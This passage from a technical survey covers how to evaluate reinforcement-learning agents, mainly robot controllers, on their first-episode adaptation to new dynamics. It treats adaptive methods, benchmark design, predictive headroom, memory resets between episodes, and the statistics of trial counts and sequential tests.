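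VariBAD belongs to the other group, known as Bayes-adaptive methods. Its encoder updates the belief after every step and passes the policy both a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty. The encoder learns to do this by predicting next states and rewards, much as in DALI. The theory behind it treats the belief b as part of the state. The agent is then in the combined state (s, b), and the reward it expects from action a is the average over everything it considers possible:

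R⁺(s, b, a) = E_b [ R(s, a) ]

An action changes both b and s, so its consequences include the information it produces. A policy that maximizes the total of these rewards is Bayes-optimal. It tests the floor when the information is worth more than the reward lost by testing, and otherwise continues with the task. In the notation of lifetimes, this objective has K = 0.

In an invented example, a floor is equally likely to be dry or oily. A fast gait scores 100 on a dry floor and 0 on an oily one, while a careful gait scores 60 on either. The robot can also press down with one foot first, which lowers its score by 2 points and reveals which floor it is on. An agent that uses posterior sampling never does this, because it acts as if its guess about the floor were correct. In its first episode, it guesses "dry" half the time and uses the fast gait, for an average of 50. Otherwise it guesses "oily"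 and scores 60, so it averages 55 overall. That is worse than a robust policy, which always uses the careful gait and scores 60. A Bayes-optimal agent presses down and then picks the right gait, for an average of 78.

RL² reaches a similar result without an explicit belief. A recurrent network updates its memory m at every step from the current state, the last action and the last reward:

m_t = f(s_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, m_{t−1})

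Training on many environments teaches the network what to remember and when to explore. The network can change its behaviour after a single step, although one trained for long lifetimes may still spend its first episode exploring.

Ball and colleagues object that PEARL and VariBAD both need several episodes. Beck and colleagues' account supports this objection for PEARL but not for VariBAD. Even PEARL's delay comes more from when it samples than from sampling itself. Grigsby and colleagues, for example, use posterior sampling to infer an unknown reward function and draw a new guess at every step. Drawing this often risks making the agent abandon a guess before it has learned anything from testing it.

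All these methods depend on the training distribution. If the encoder can't represent a new kind of dynamics, more test data won't help. Methods like RL² adapt quickly because they have learned which possibilities to expect, and Beck and colleagues report that these methods often struggle outside the range they trained on.

### Gradient adaptation

MAML changes the weights of the policy itself. It runs a starting policy with weights φ_0, collects data D_0 and takes a step in the direction that should increase the return:

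φ_1 = φ_0 + α ∇Ĵ(D_0, φ_0)

Here Ĵ is the return estimated from the data, ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase, and α is the step size. Training sets φ_0 so that the policy does well after the update.

The method has to wait because it estimates this direction from returns. A policy gradient makes an action more likely if a high return followed it and less likely if a low one did, and the return isn't available until the episode ends. One episode is also seldom enough, because luck affects the return too. Suppose chance moves the return up or down by 30 points and a better action adds 10. Averaging over nine episodes reduces the noise to 10 points, which is still as large as the effect. In Beck and colleagues' example of a hot stove, an agent like RL² can learn to touch the stove no more than once, whereas MAML may touch it several times before its estimate is good enough.

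MAML's training usually doesn't score the first episode, so a first-episode score mostly measures something MAML wasn't trained to do. MAML also needs rewards in the test environment to update.

A method that adapts through policy gradients can learn things its designers didn't anticipate. An RL² agent that never saw a stove in training is unlikely to learn to use one, but policy gradients keep improving the policy on a new task given enough data. Improvement isn't guaranteed at every step, because a noisy gradient estimate can make the policy worse. Engineers can combine the two approaches by letting an agent like RL² adapt through its memory first, then fine-tuning its weights if the environment is too unfamiliar.

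A variant called CAVIA updates only a short vector that the policy takes as input and leaves the policy's weights fixed. Beck and colleagues note that adjusting fewer numbers can reduce overfitting to a small amount of data. CAVIA still computes the update with a policy gradient, so it also needs episodes and rewards.

### Behaviour foundation models under new dynamics

Behaviour foundation models have a different requirement, because their designers built them to handle new rewards. One network turns each state into a list of features φ(s), and the model assumes that a weighted sum of these features can express any reward:

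r(s) = φ(s) · w

A second network, ψ(s, a, w), predicts the discounted total of future features if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy for w. Multiplying this prediction by w gives the expected return, so the agent can choose good actions for any w without further training. To set a new task, the standard method needs a dataset of states labeled with rewards, and it uses linear regression to find the w that best fits those rewards.

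This procedure doesn't identify the dynamics, so if the training data come from several environments, ψ averages over their futures. Bobrin and colleagues show the effect in a small grid where the position of the doors varies between layouts. A model trained on one layout heads for the correct door, but one trained on a mixture fails to single it out, even in a layout it was trained on. Their upper bound on the resulting loss gets looser with every environment added, though they point out that the extra data may compensate.

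The remedy is an encoder that summarizes a set of transitions as a vector h and passes it to ψ. A second version also draws the training values of w from a region around h, so that different dynamics use different parts of the space and interfere less. The two versions earned up to twice the return of earlier methods. The encoder still needs a short trajectory from the test environment as its trial episode.

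Grigsby and colleagues avoid that separate trajectory by estimating the context at every step. Their encoder is trained both to infer which action led from one observation to the next and to predict an internal summary of what comes next. They tested it on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to reproduce movements from 4.6 hours of recorded human motion. During training, they varied the wind's strength and direction and set gravity between 0.8 and 1.2 times normal. The table gives the average error in joint positions, where lower is better.

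| Training | In-range error | Out-of-range error |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied, without a context estimate | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with an estimate trained to predict the next state | 125.3 | 149.3 |
| Varied, with an estimate trained to predict an internal summary | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Varying the dynamics without inferring them made the robot perform worse in range and much better out of range. The in-range loss is another case of the averaging problem. While getting up from the ground, the robot sometimes braced against a wind that wasn't there and lost its balance. The better of the two context estimates recovered about 72% of the in-range loss.

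In out-of-range wind, varied training alone reduced the error by 43.1 points, and the same estimate reduced it by a further 5.7. Augmented World Models showed a similar split. In both cases, an agent that can't adapt at all would show much of what looks like adaptation to unseen dynamics, so a robust policy trained on the same variety is an essential baseline. Grigsby and colleagues give no error bars for the humanoid results and don't state how strong the out-of-range wind was, so the 5.7 points are weaker evidence than the 43.1. However, the four models rank in the same order on three other measures of tracking error.

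A new reward can take much longer to infer than new dynamics. In one of Grigsby and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to navigate through hidden wind to goals in an area excluded from training. It had to infer w from the rewards it received, and it kept improving for more than 20 episodes. When only the dynamics change, an evaluator can avoid this delay by fitting w to old recordings beforehand, as long as those recordings include the kinds of states the robot will visit.

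### The requirements side by side

Any of these agents can run with K = 0. The table lists what each needs before it can adapt to the test dynamics. The behaviour foundation models use rewards only to define the task, so they need none during the test if w is already fitted.

| Method | Needed before the scored episode | Needed during the scored episode | Uses rewards to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
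| Robust policy | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Augmented World Models | Nothing | Up to about 100 steps | No |
| Policy-dynamics value function | Nothing | Up to four steps | No |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation, SPARC | Nothing | A short history of steps | No |
| DALI | Nothing | A short window of steps | No |
| VariBAD, RL² | Nothing | Some steps, depending on what the agent observes | Yes, as normally built |
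| PEARL | Usually one or more whole episodes | Nothing further | Yes |
| MAML | Whole episodes, often several | Nothing further | Yes |
| Standard behaviour foundation model | A dataset labelled with rewards | Cannot adapt to new dynamics | Only to set the task |
| Bobrin and colleagues' version | The same dataset and a short trajectory from the test environment | Nothing further | Only to set the task |
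| Grigsby and colleagues' version | The same dataset, or episodes in which to infer the reward | Some steps | Only to set the task |

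## Choosing test dynamics that call for adaptation

If one fixed policy handles every test context well, a robust policy and an agent with a context encoder will get similar scores whatever K and H are, so the evaluator learns little about adaptation.

### Parameters, ranges and combinations

The test should vary parameters that can change in service and that the simulator exposes. Many benchmarks generate each environment from a random seed. Kirk and colleagues point out that such a benchmark can only show how performance depends on the number of training environments, because researchers can't set a parameter such as friction on its own. They recommend combining random generation with parameters that the researcher controls.

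Different parameter values can produce the same dynamics. Doubling both the mass of a cart on a level, frictionless track and the strength of its motor leaves its acceleration unchanged, so the two settings are effectively one context.

In-range tests use new values from within the training span. They can show whether an agent has memorised its training contexts, but they are often too easy to distinguish between good methods. Benad and colleagues trained eight kinds of agent on 20 contexts per task, and each agent's average in-range score was within 0.01 of its training score on a 0-to-1 scale. Röder and colleagues tested several agents on Ball-in-Cup, a simulated task of swinging a ball on a string into a cup, and all of them scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in range.

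Tests outside the training range revealed differences between the agents. Training covered gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s², while the tests went as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6 and extended the range of string lengths similarly. With both parameters out of range and direct readings of the state, the best agent's score fell to 0.37, and an agent without a context encoder scored about 0.20. When only one parameter was out of range, the best score was 0.68.

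As in the Pendulum tests, some out-of-range values may lower the best score any policy could reach. Röder and colleagues also tested a simulated walker with its motors at a tenth of their normal strength, and perhaps no policy could make it walk. An average over the whole range can hide such cases, so the evaluator should report a score for each value.

Two parameters can also each be within their training range but form a combination not seen in training. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies either friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. The table adds a column for grip, because the largest force a foot can apply before slipping is proportional to friction times gravity.

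| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test | Grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | In range | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | New combination | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Out of range | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Out of range | 1.65 |

Grip during training never falls below 0.5. The new combination halves that minimum, so a robot could fail the test because the floor is slipperier than any it has met, even though both parameter values are familiar. Setting friction and gravity both to 0.8 would test combination more cleanly, because the resulting grip of 0.64 is within the training range. That point also meets Kirk and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires a new combination to lie between training contexts, in their convex hull. Their own example, with both values at 0.5, is outside the hull.

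Varying one parameter at a time shows which one causes a failure but misses interactions between parameters. A full grid covers them but grows quickly, since five values for each of four parameters make 625 contexts.

### Changes during an episode

When the dynamics change mid-episode, as in the earlier tests with a four-legged robot and a simulated runner, the agent has to discard evidence that no longer applies. Such tests can expose an agent that commits to one policy at the start or one whose memory is too long. Benad and colleagues used a window of 128 steps for their larger tasks. At 50 decisions per second, an agent with that window would mix old and new evidence for about 2.6 seconds after a change.

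When the dynamics change partway through an episode, an evaluator can't tell from the total return whether the agent was slow to detect the change or performed poorly under the new dynamics. The evaluator can score the parts before and after the change separately, then compare the second part with episodes that had the new dynamics from the start. The time of the change should also vary, because an agent trained with a change at step 500 could learn the schedule.

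### Predictive headroom

Even a wide range of randomized dynamics may not require an agent to infer anything. Smirnov and colleagues measure how much there is to infer with a quantity they call predictive headroom:

headroom = I(c; s′ | s, a)

This is the mutual information between the context c and the next state s′, given the current state s and action a. It is the average improvement in a perfect prediction of the next state when the predictor also learns the context. To calculate it, they compare the transition function of the active context with a mixture over all contexts:

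I(c; s′ | s, a) = E [ D_KL( P_c(· | s, a) ‖ P̄(· | s, a) ) ]

The mixture P̄ weights each context by its probability, given that the agent takes action a in state s. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. E averages over the contexts, states and actions in the collected data. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The earlier example of a foot that slips on 10% of steps on a dry floor and 60% on an oily one shows why the weights matter. If both floors are equally likely in the current state, knowing the floor is worth 0.148 nats. But if the robot is in a splayed stance that it reaches almost only on oil, the stance alone makes oil 97% likely, and knowing the floor is worth only 0.016 nats, even though the floors differ as much as before. A policy with no memory could respond to the stance and do nearly as well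 as one with a context encoder.

Smirnov and colleagues demonstrate this effect in a small grid world with a hidden wind. After each action, the wind may push the agent one cell along each axis, with a strength and direction that stay fixed for the episode. The agent starts in one corner and acts at random for up to 256 steps. From 5,000 such episodes, they calculate three quantities:

1. They first compare the winds across all 1,008 combinations of position, direction and action in the grid, whether or not the agent visits them. This is the fixed reference.
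2. They then count each combination as often as the agent actually encounters it, but still treat all winds as equally likely there.
3. Finally, they weight the winds by how often each one brings the agent to that state. This gives the headroom.

They repeat the calculation in two other environments, one where actions fail with a hidden probability and another where a moving point is pulled toward one of four hidden corners.

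| Environment | Fixed reference | Visited states, contexts equally likely | Headroom at visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Failing actions | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Hidden pull | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The winds differ a lot on paper, but less than a tenth of the difference remains as headroom. The agent spends time against walls, where the wind can't push it any further, and this removes 29% of the difference. The last step removes 88% of what is left, because an agent that has drifted to one side was probably pushed there by the wind, so its position already shows which way the wind blows.

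In the second environment, headroom is low because the failure probability hardly changes the next state, even though it ranges from 0 to 90%. Four of the seven actions, such as picking up an object, do nothing in an empty grid, so it makes no difference whether they fail. The evaluator can fix this by changing the actions or the parameter. In the wind world, the evaluator would instead have to stop the state from revealing the context. A wider parameter range doesn't reliably fix either problem.

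Unequal episode lengths can also produce low headroom. If the robot falls within seconds on oil and walks for minutes on a dry floor, nearly all the pooled data come from the dry floor. A predictor could then output "dry" every time and rarely be wrong, even if the state contained no information about the floor. Equal episode lengths, as in the hidden-pull environment, prevent this.

### What resets and episode length change

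If the state accumulates evidence about the context, resetting the state should remove that evidence. Smirnov and colleagues tested this by moving the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps without changing the wind. Headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411. With a reset every two steps, it reached 0.723. That is more than the 0.620 in the middle column of the table, so the resets must also have changed which states the agent visited. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of removing evidence.

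A partial reset can leave most of the evidence about the context in place. In the hidden-pull environment, resetting the position every ten steps raised headroom by only 28%, because the velocity still showed the direction of the pull. Setting the velocity to zero as well raised headroom by 324%. The starting state can also reveal the context. If a robot settles lower under a heavy load before the episode begins, its first joint readings already indicate the load.

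Short episodes make memory more useful. In one long episode, most steps come after the state has begun to reveal the context, so average headroom may be low. In a lifetime of several short episodes, each reset removes that evidence from the state but leaves the dynamics unchanged, so only an agent with persistent memory keeps what it learned. An evaluator who changes the episode length or the reset procedure should measure headroom again before comparing results.

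All three environments are synthetic, and the researchers knew their transition functions exactly. The agents acted at random, whereas a trained policy would visit other states, where headroom could be much higher or lower. The measure also covers only one step, and the researchers didn't train policies or compare returns, so the study can't show how much headroom is needed for an encoder to improve performance. An encoder might also make learning easier when headroom is low.

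An evaluator can estimate headroom for a particular agent by logging the true context and training two models to predict the next state, one with the context as input and one without. The estimate is the difference in their log loss on new episodes, although model errors will distort it.

### Contexts that need opposite actions

High headroom doesn't guarantee that adaptation will help. Extra mass changes how far each push moves a cart, which matters for predicting its motion, but pushing toward the goal is right at any mass. Benad and colleagues therefore built their Actuator Inversion Benchmark from contexts that change the best action.

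In its simplest task, the agent pushes a point across a plane toward a goal. The context consists of the point's mass and a hidden switch c, which is either +1 or −1:

P_c(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, c · a)

When c is −1, every push acts in the opposite direction. A fixed policy π then has the same effect as the opposite policy, −π, would have with normal wiring. If J is the return with normal wiring and both settings are equally likely, the average return of π is

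½ [ J(π) + J(−π) ]

Suppose the controls are reversed in half of the test episodes. The average score of a policy that always acts as if the wiring were normal can be high only if that policy and its opposite both succeed. If pushing toward the goal earns 78 points and pushing away earns none, this policy averages 39. An agent that identifies whether the controls are reversed could earn close to 78 in both cases.

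Nine of the 14 tasks in the main comparison contain a conflict of this kind. Some reverse the motors, and others swap two control channels. One has no switch, but its state x changes at the rate c₁a + c₂a², where a is the action. The agent has to keep x near zero, so the right direction for a small action depends on the sign of c₁. The other five tasks vary only ordinary physical quantities, such as gravity, friction and motor strength.

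Both switch settings appear in training and in every test set, and only the physical quantities go outside their training range. In the simplest task, the mass ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and from 0.1 to 2 in the out-of-range test. The agent therefore has to recognise which of two familiar switch settings is active, which is easier than coping with an unfamiliar kind of fault.

The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last agent infers the context with an encoder, and a second network uses the estimate to generate some of the policy's weights.

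| Agent | Ordinary variation, in range | Ordinary variation, out of range | Conflicting actions, in range | Conflicting actions, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context or memory | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| True context as an extra input | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| True context used to generate weights | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Recurrent memory | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
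| Inferred context used to generate weights | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The policy without context or memory scored close behind the others on tasks with ordinary variation, but little more than half as much as the rest on tasks that required conflicting actions. Benad and colleagues report that their method beat this policy by 58.1% on out-of-range dynamics. That figure combines a 97.3% gain on the conflicting tasks with a 7.3% gain on the ordinary ones, so it would have been very different with another mix of tasks.

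The conflicting tasks are also limited as a test of inference, because the changes they use are easy to detect. A few pushes reveal a reversed motor, whereas a small change in friction is harder to identify. Failing to detect the reversal is also far more serious, because the agent then does the opposite of what it should. Success on these tasks shows that an agent can reliably identify an obvious change, which matters for a robot with crossed wires or a mirrored joint, but it is weak evidence that the agent would notice a slightly slippery floor.

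An evaluator who reuses the benchmark's code for a zero-shot test should also check what the agent's memory contains at the first step. The training procedure initially fills the encoder's window with transitions from a random policy, and doing the same in the test environment would give the agent data from that environment before the test starts.

### Reference agents

Three reference agents make it possible to tell whether a test calls for adaptation and how much of the possible benefit an agent achieves:

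- A blind policy is a robust policy without memory, trained on the same contexts as the agent under test.
- A told agent trains on the same contexts and also receives the true context, in training and in the test.
- A specialist trains directly on the test dynamics.

The blind policy must have no memory, because an agent with memory can infer the context. Benad and colleagues class their recurrent agent as unaware of context, but it scored 0.78 on the in-range conflicting tasks, compared with 0.44 for the policy without memory.

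For the best possible policy of each kind, the returns must satisfy

J(blind) ≤ J(inferring) ≤ J(told)

An inferring agent can ignore its history and act like the blind policy. A told agent with memory can do whatever the inferring agent does, and it also knows the context from the first step. The gap between the told agent's score and the blind policy's is therefore the most that inference can add. On the ordinary in-range tasks, the blind policy scores 0.79 and the told agent 0.84, so even perfect inference would add at most 0.05. On the conflicting tasks, the gap is 0.36.

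Trained agents only approximate this bound, and the score of either the told agent or the blind policy can be misleading. On the conflicting tasks, the best inferring agent beat both told agents. Out of range, a told agent may respond badly to unfamiliar context values, as the one in Gran Turismo did with unusual cars. When tested out of range on the task with coefficients c₁ and c₂, the two told agents scored 126 and 172, although they received the same information. The blind policy scored 63, so the estimated gap is 63 or 109 points, depending on which told agent is used. Using the strongest available told agent reduces this problem.

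The trained blind policy can also score lower than a simple fixed policy would. On the simplest reversed-motor task, it scored 17 in range, while the better of the told agents scored 78. If half the contexts have normal wiring, a policy that always assumes normal wiring would score about 39. The measured gap of 61 points therefore overstates what inference can add, since the told agent would beat this fixed policy by only about 39 points. Evaluators should include fixed policies like this one alongside the trained blind agent.

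A specialist can show whether the remaining shortfall is avoidable. On the ordinary tasks, the better of the agents told the dynamics scored only 0.58 outside the training range. Benad and colleagues scale returns by fixed limits for each task, so 0.58 might be close to the best any policy could do under extreme gravity. If a specialist scored 0.60, the low scores would reflect a hard test. If it scored 0.85, the other agents would be failing to extrapolate, and better inference alone might not do much for those that have to infer the dynamics.

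Training specialists for 20 contexts, with ten runs each, would take 200 runs. Training them only for the most extreme contexts would take fewer and still answer much of the question. Their scores should appear separately from the ranking because they were trained on the test dynamics.

### Training on few contexts

The same test contexts are harder for an agent that has trained on fewer contexts. Kirk and colleagues note that even slightly more varied training contexts can improve performance, whereas more episodes in the same contexts often add little. If friction and gravity never vary together in training, the agent can't learn from its data that they are independent.

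At the extreme, an agent trains in a single context. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, use knowledge of the physics to make up for the missing variety. Their method takes a recorded transition and estimates what the next state would have been in a nearby context:

s̄′ = s′ + (∂s′/∂c) · Δc

Here Δc is the change in context, and the derivative is the rate at which the next state changes with the context. The method adjusts the reward similarly, and the agent then trains on the altered transitions.

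Suppose a push increases the speed of a 1 kg cart by 0.2 m/s. For a 1.1 kg cart, the formula predicts an increase of 0.18 m/s, close to the true 0.182. For a 1.5 kg cart it predicts 0.1 instead of 0.133, and for a 2 kg cart it predicts no increase instead of 0.1. Chapman and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics and rewards are sufficiently smooth, the error in the estimated value of actions grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context. The guarantee is therefore useful only for nearby contexts and offers little reassurance about an abrupt change such as swapped wiring.

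Chapman and colleagues compare their method with ordinary training in one context and with domain randomization around that context. They treat the randomized agent as an ideal because it receives exact data from the neighbouring contexts. On a pendulum task with varied gravity and goals, their method and the randomized agent both consistently beat ordinary training. On simulated running robots, the two usually performed similarly, but those tests varied the target speed or direction, not the physics, so they are evidence about new goals more than about new dynamics.

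The agents also received the true context as an input throughout, and the method needs the derivatives of the dynamics, so these experiments don't test whether an agent can identify unfamiliar physics. They are more like tests of an agent that is told the context and has trained with very little variety. To test such a method on new dynamics, an evaluator should choose physical contexts at several distances from the training context and report the score at each distance.

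## Running enough episodes to measure first-episode performance

An evaluator can run many first episodes by erasing what the agent learned in each one before starting the next. The zero-shot score is the average over these episodes. This average includes the benefit of practice if the erasing is incomplete, and it depends largely on luck if the episodes are too few or too alike.

### Clearing what the agent has learned

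Suppose an agent earns 85 in a fresh episode and 90 in any episode where it remembers the context. A script runs the agent ten times in one context without clearing its memory. The first run earns 85 and the other nine earn 90, so the average is 89.5, which overstates first-episode performance by 4.5. A robust policy that earns 87 every time would rank below this agent, even though it does better in a first episode. Adding more runs slightly increases the error by moving the average closer to 90, and it also narrows the confidence interval around that average.

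Leftover memory can also lower a score. If the script moves from an oily floor to a dry one without clearing the agent's memory, the agent starts the dry-floor episode with evidence that the floor is oily.

Before each zero-shot episode, the evaluator should deal with five things:

- Recurrent state. The script should set the memory of an agent like RL² back to its usual starting value.
- The context estimate. The script also has to empty the window of transitions behind the estimate, or the encoder will compute the same estimate again at the next step.
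- Normalization statistics. Many policies rescale each sensor reading by a running average and spread. If these keep updating during the test, they absorb information such as the typical joint torque under a 15 kg load, so the script should freeze them at their training values. The encoder that Benad and colleagues use avoids the problem because it rescales each input by that input's own average size.
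- Weights. An agent may update its weights during the scored episode if the protocol allows it, but the script should then reload the original weights, along with the optimizer's state and any stored transitions.
- The developer's own tuning. No script can erase this, so the evaluator needs contexts that the developer hasn't tested on.

Tuning can inflate a score a lot. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions of an agent on the test contexts, each with a standard error of 8 points, the best result will be about 15 points too high on average. Hickok avoided this in *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a low-cost robot arm, by using a separate set of 39 episodes to choose which saved version of each policy to test. Guo and colleagues apply a similar rule while their phone-operating agent practises. When the agent's notes on an app are revised after some attempts, the rewards from those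 attempts don't count towards the new notes' score, which is based on later attempts.

In a simulator, an evaluator can check for leaks by running the same context with the same random seed at the start and end of the schedule. The two episodes should match step for step. On a real robot, returns that rise over the session suggest a leak, although warm motors could also raise them.

Recorded data can also lose the boundaries between episodes. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the published code and data for a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot. The data file joined ten episodes without marking where each one ended, so 352 of its 9,961 training windows spanned two episodes. Training on these windows did no measurable harm, but in a zero-shot test, such a window would give a context encoder evidence from an earlier episode.

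### More contexts or more repeats

Returns vary because some contexts are harder than others and because luck differs between episodes in the same context. The return of episode j in context i is

G_ij = μ + b_i + w_ij

where μ is the score to estimate, b_i is the effect of the context and w_ij is the luck of that episode. Let σ_b and σ_w be the standard deviations of b and w.

Averaging n episodes in one context reduces the variance due to luck to σ_w²/n. It doesn't reduce the effect of the context, because all n returns contain the same b_i. The average for one context therefore has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/n. Averaging over M independently chosen contexts divides this by M:

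variance of the mean = σ_b²/M + σ_w²/(Mn)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The table shows it for σ_b = 100 and σ_w = 50.

| Contexts (M) | Episodes per context (n) | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 25.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 22.6 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 22.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 7.9 |

With 20 contexts, running 20,000 episodes barely reduces the standard error compared with running 20. Running one episode in each of 200 contexts cuts the standard error by about two-thirds compared with the design Benad and colleagues used, which ran 10 episodes in each of 20 contexts.

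In a simulator, a new context usually costs nothing, so one episode in each is the best choice for estimating the average. On a real robot, someone has to change the load or the floor. If a change of context costs C and an episode costs c, the most efficient number of episodes per context is

n = (σ_w/σ_b) · √(C/c)

With the same standard deviations and a change that costs as much as 16 episodes, n is 2.

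The σ_b term applies when the test contexts are a sample from a wider range. If a robot will only ever carry 20 known loads and the evaluator tests all of them, the term disappears, and ten episodes with each load give a standard error of 3.5.

### Variation between training runs

Training the same method again with a different random seed produces a different policy. If the evaluator wants to judge the method, this adds another source of error. With S training runs, all tested in the same M contexts, the variance becomes

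σ_s²/S + σ_b²/M + σ_w²/(SMn)

where σ_s is the standard deviation between training runs. (The formula ignores the possibility that each run has its own weak contexts.) Suppose σ_s is 40 and each policy runs once in 200 contexts. The standard error is then 40.8 with one training run, 19.3 with five and 14.5 with ten. A customer who is buying one particular trained policy can leave out the σ_s term, because the other runs are irrelevant to that robot.

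Benad and colleagues trained each agent with ten seeds and reported the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. This keeps one extreme run from distorting a comparison, but it also discards the worst runs, and an engineer who can train only once might get one of those.

Confidence intervals have to reflect the number of independent results. The bootstrap, a common method, resamples the data at random and records how much the average changes. It should resample whole contexts and whole training runs, because resampling single episodes treats ten repeats in one context as ten separate contexts. Singh's recording, for example, contained 9,609 usable windows but only 20 independent trajectories for testing predictions 368 steps ahead. One of the main comparisons had four trajectories, so a standard exact test couldn't give a p-value below 1/8, however large the effect.

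### Success rates

A few attempts are too few to measure rare failures, even if all of them succeed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. So if 60 first attempts all succeed, the failure rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts, again with no failures. The adapted robot that Dai and colleagues tested on oil completed all five runs, which by the same calculation is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

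Comparing two policies takes more episodes. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of episodes per policy is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a success rate of 80% from one of 70% takes 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 episodes per policy. Telling 80% from 60% takes about 80 episodes per policy. Robot studies often run between 10 and 60 trials, and 50 per policy are enough to detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more.

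These numbers apply when every attempt takes place in a new context. Ten attempts with the same load on the same floor tend to succeed or fail together. If the outcomes of any two attempts in the same context have a correlation of 0.5, then 60 attempts spread evenly over six contexts provide only about as much information as 11 independent ones.

The results also depend on how success is defined. Some policies in Singh's audit never fell because they stood still, so they would have had a perfect score if Singh had only counted falls. Singh instead scored how closely the robot followed the commanded speed and direction, and gave zero for every step after a fall. Standing still earned 0.07 on this scale, and a good walking policy earned 0.94.

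### Stopping early

Evaluators can run fewer real episodes by stopping once the answer is clear, but doing so invalidates an ordinary significance test. Someone who runs 50 episodes, finds no significant difference, and tests again after 50 more has two chances to get a false positive. Applying a 5% test after each of five equal batches raises the false-positive rate to about 14%.

A sequential test lets evaluators check the results repeatedly as trials run. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) presents one for tasks scored as success or failure. The evaluator sets the error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, then checks after every trial. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, but it is inconclusive when the two policies perform too similarly to tell apart.

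Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial credit, with scores between 0 and 1. Their test keeps a running total of the evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each policy has run once more, the evaluator multiplies X by

1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. The test declares the new policy better when X reaches 20, for a 5% error rate. If the new policy is no better, X behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or losing game, and the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time. With ξ = 0.5, eight rounds in which only the new policy succeeds bring X to 25.6.

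They applied such tests to recorded results from five real manipulation tasks, with up to 50 trials per policy on each. When trials were scored only as success or failure, the tests saved 16–25% of the trials and were conclusive on two tasks. With partial credit, the tests saved about 45% and were conclusive on four. For a walking robot, partial credit could be the share of the course it completes before falling.

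Ranking many policies is harder because the number of pairs grows quickly. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and a simple correction splits the permitted error among all of them. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reassigns the error allowance of each decided pair to the undecided pairs, and runs more trials of the policies in those pairs. For four policies from RoboArena, a public comparison of robot policies on real arms, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as the simple correction. RoboArena's own method always gives a complete ranking. With seven policies, it changed the order of the middle four as the data grew from 2,450 to 5,106 evaluations, while AnyRank left those four tied.

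All of these tests assume independent episodes, so memory carried over from one episode to the next makes both the scores and the comparison unreliable. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, because a test is more likely to stop just after a lucky run. An evaluator who needs to estimate the size of the gap should run a fixed number of fresh episodes after the test stops.

### Using the same starting conditions

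Testing two policies in the same contexts removes much of the noise from a comparison, because a hard context lowers both scores. With the earlier standard deviations and 20 contexts of ten episodes each, the standard error of the difference between two policies is 32 points if they are tested in separate contexts, and about 11 points if they share contexts and the context effects have a correlation of 0.9.

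Hickok matched starting conditions on a real table by projecting the outline of each object into the overhead camera's view. The learned policies ran in alternating blocks so that slow changes in the equipment wouldn't favour one of them. Each of the five policies attempted the same 45 layouts. The best succeeded in 29 and the next best in 24. Only the layouts where these two had different results help to separate them, and the leader won ten of those and lost five. A fair coin flipped 15 times would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time, so the real trials don't establish which of the two is better.

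### Simulators and world models as stand-ins

Replacing real episodes with simulated ones would save the most. Robotics researchers tested this extensively in 2025 and 2026, mostly with arms that handle objects, by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots and comparing the results.

Simulators often rank policies well but get their success rates wrong. Hickok's simulator put all five policies in the same order as the real arm, but it overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of the 67 attempts whose outcomes differed between simulation and reality, 57 succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. Part of the cause was an error in the simulated dynamics. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock aside. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Simulation identified the better of two policies in eight of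 nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage points.

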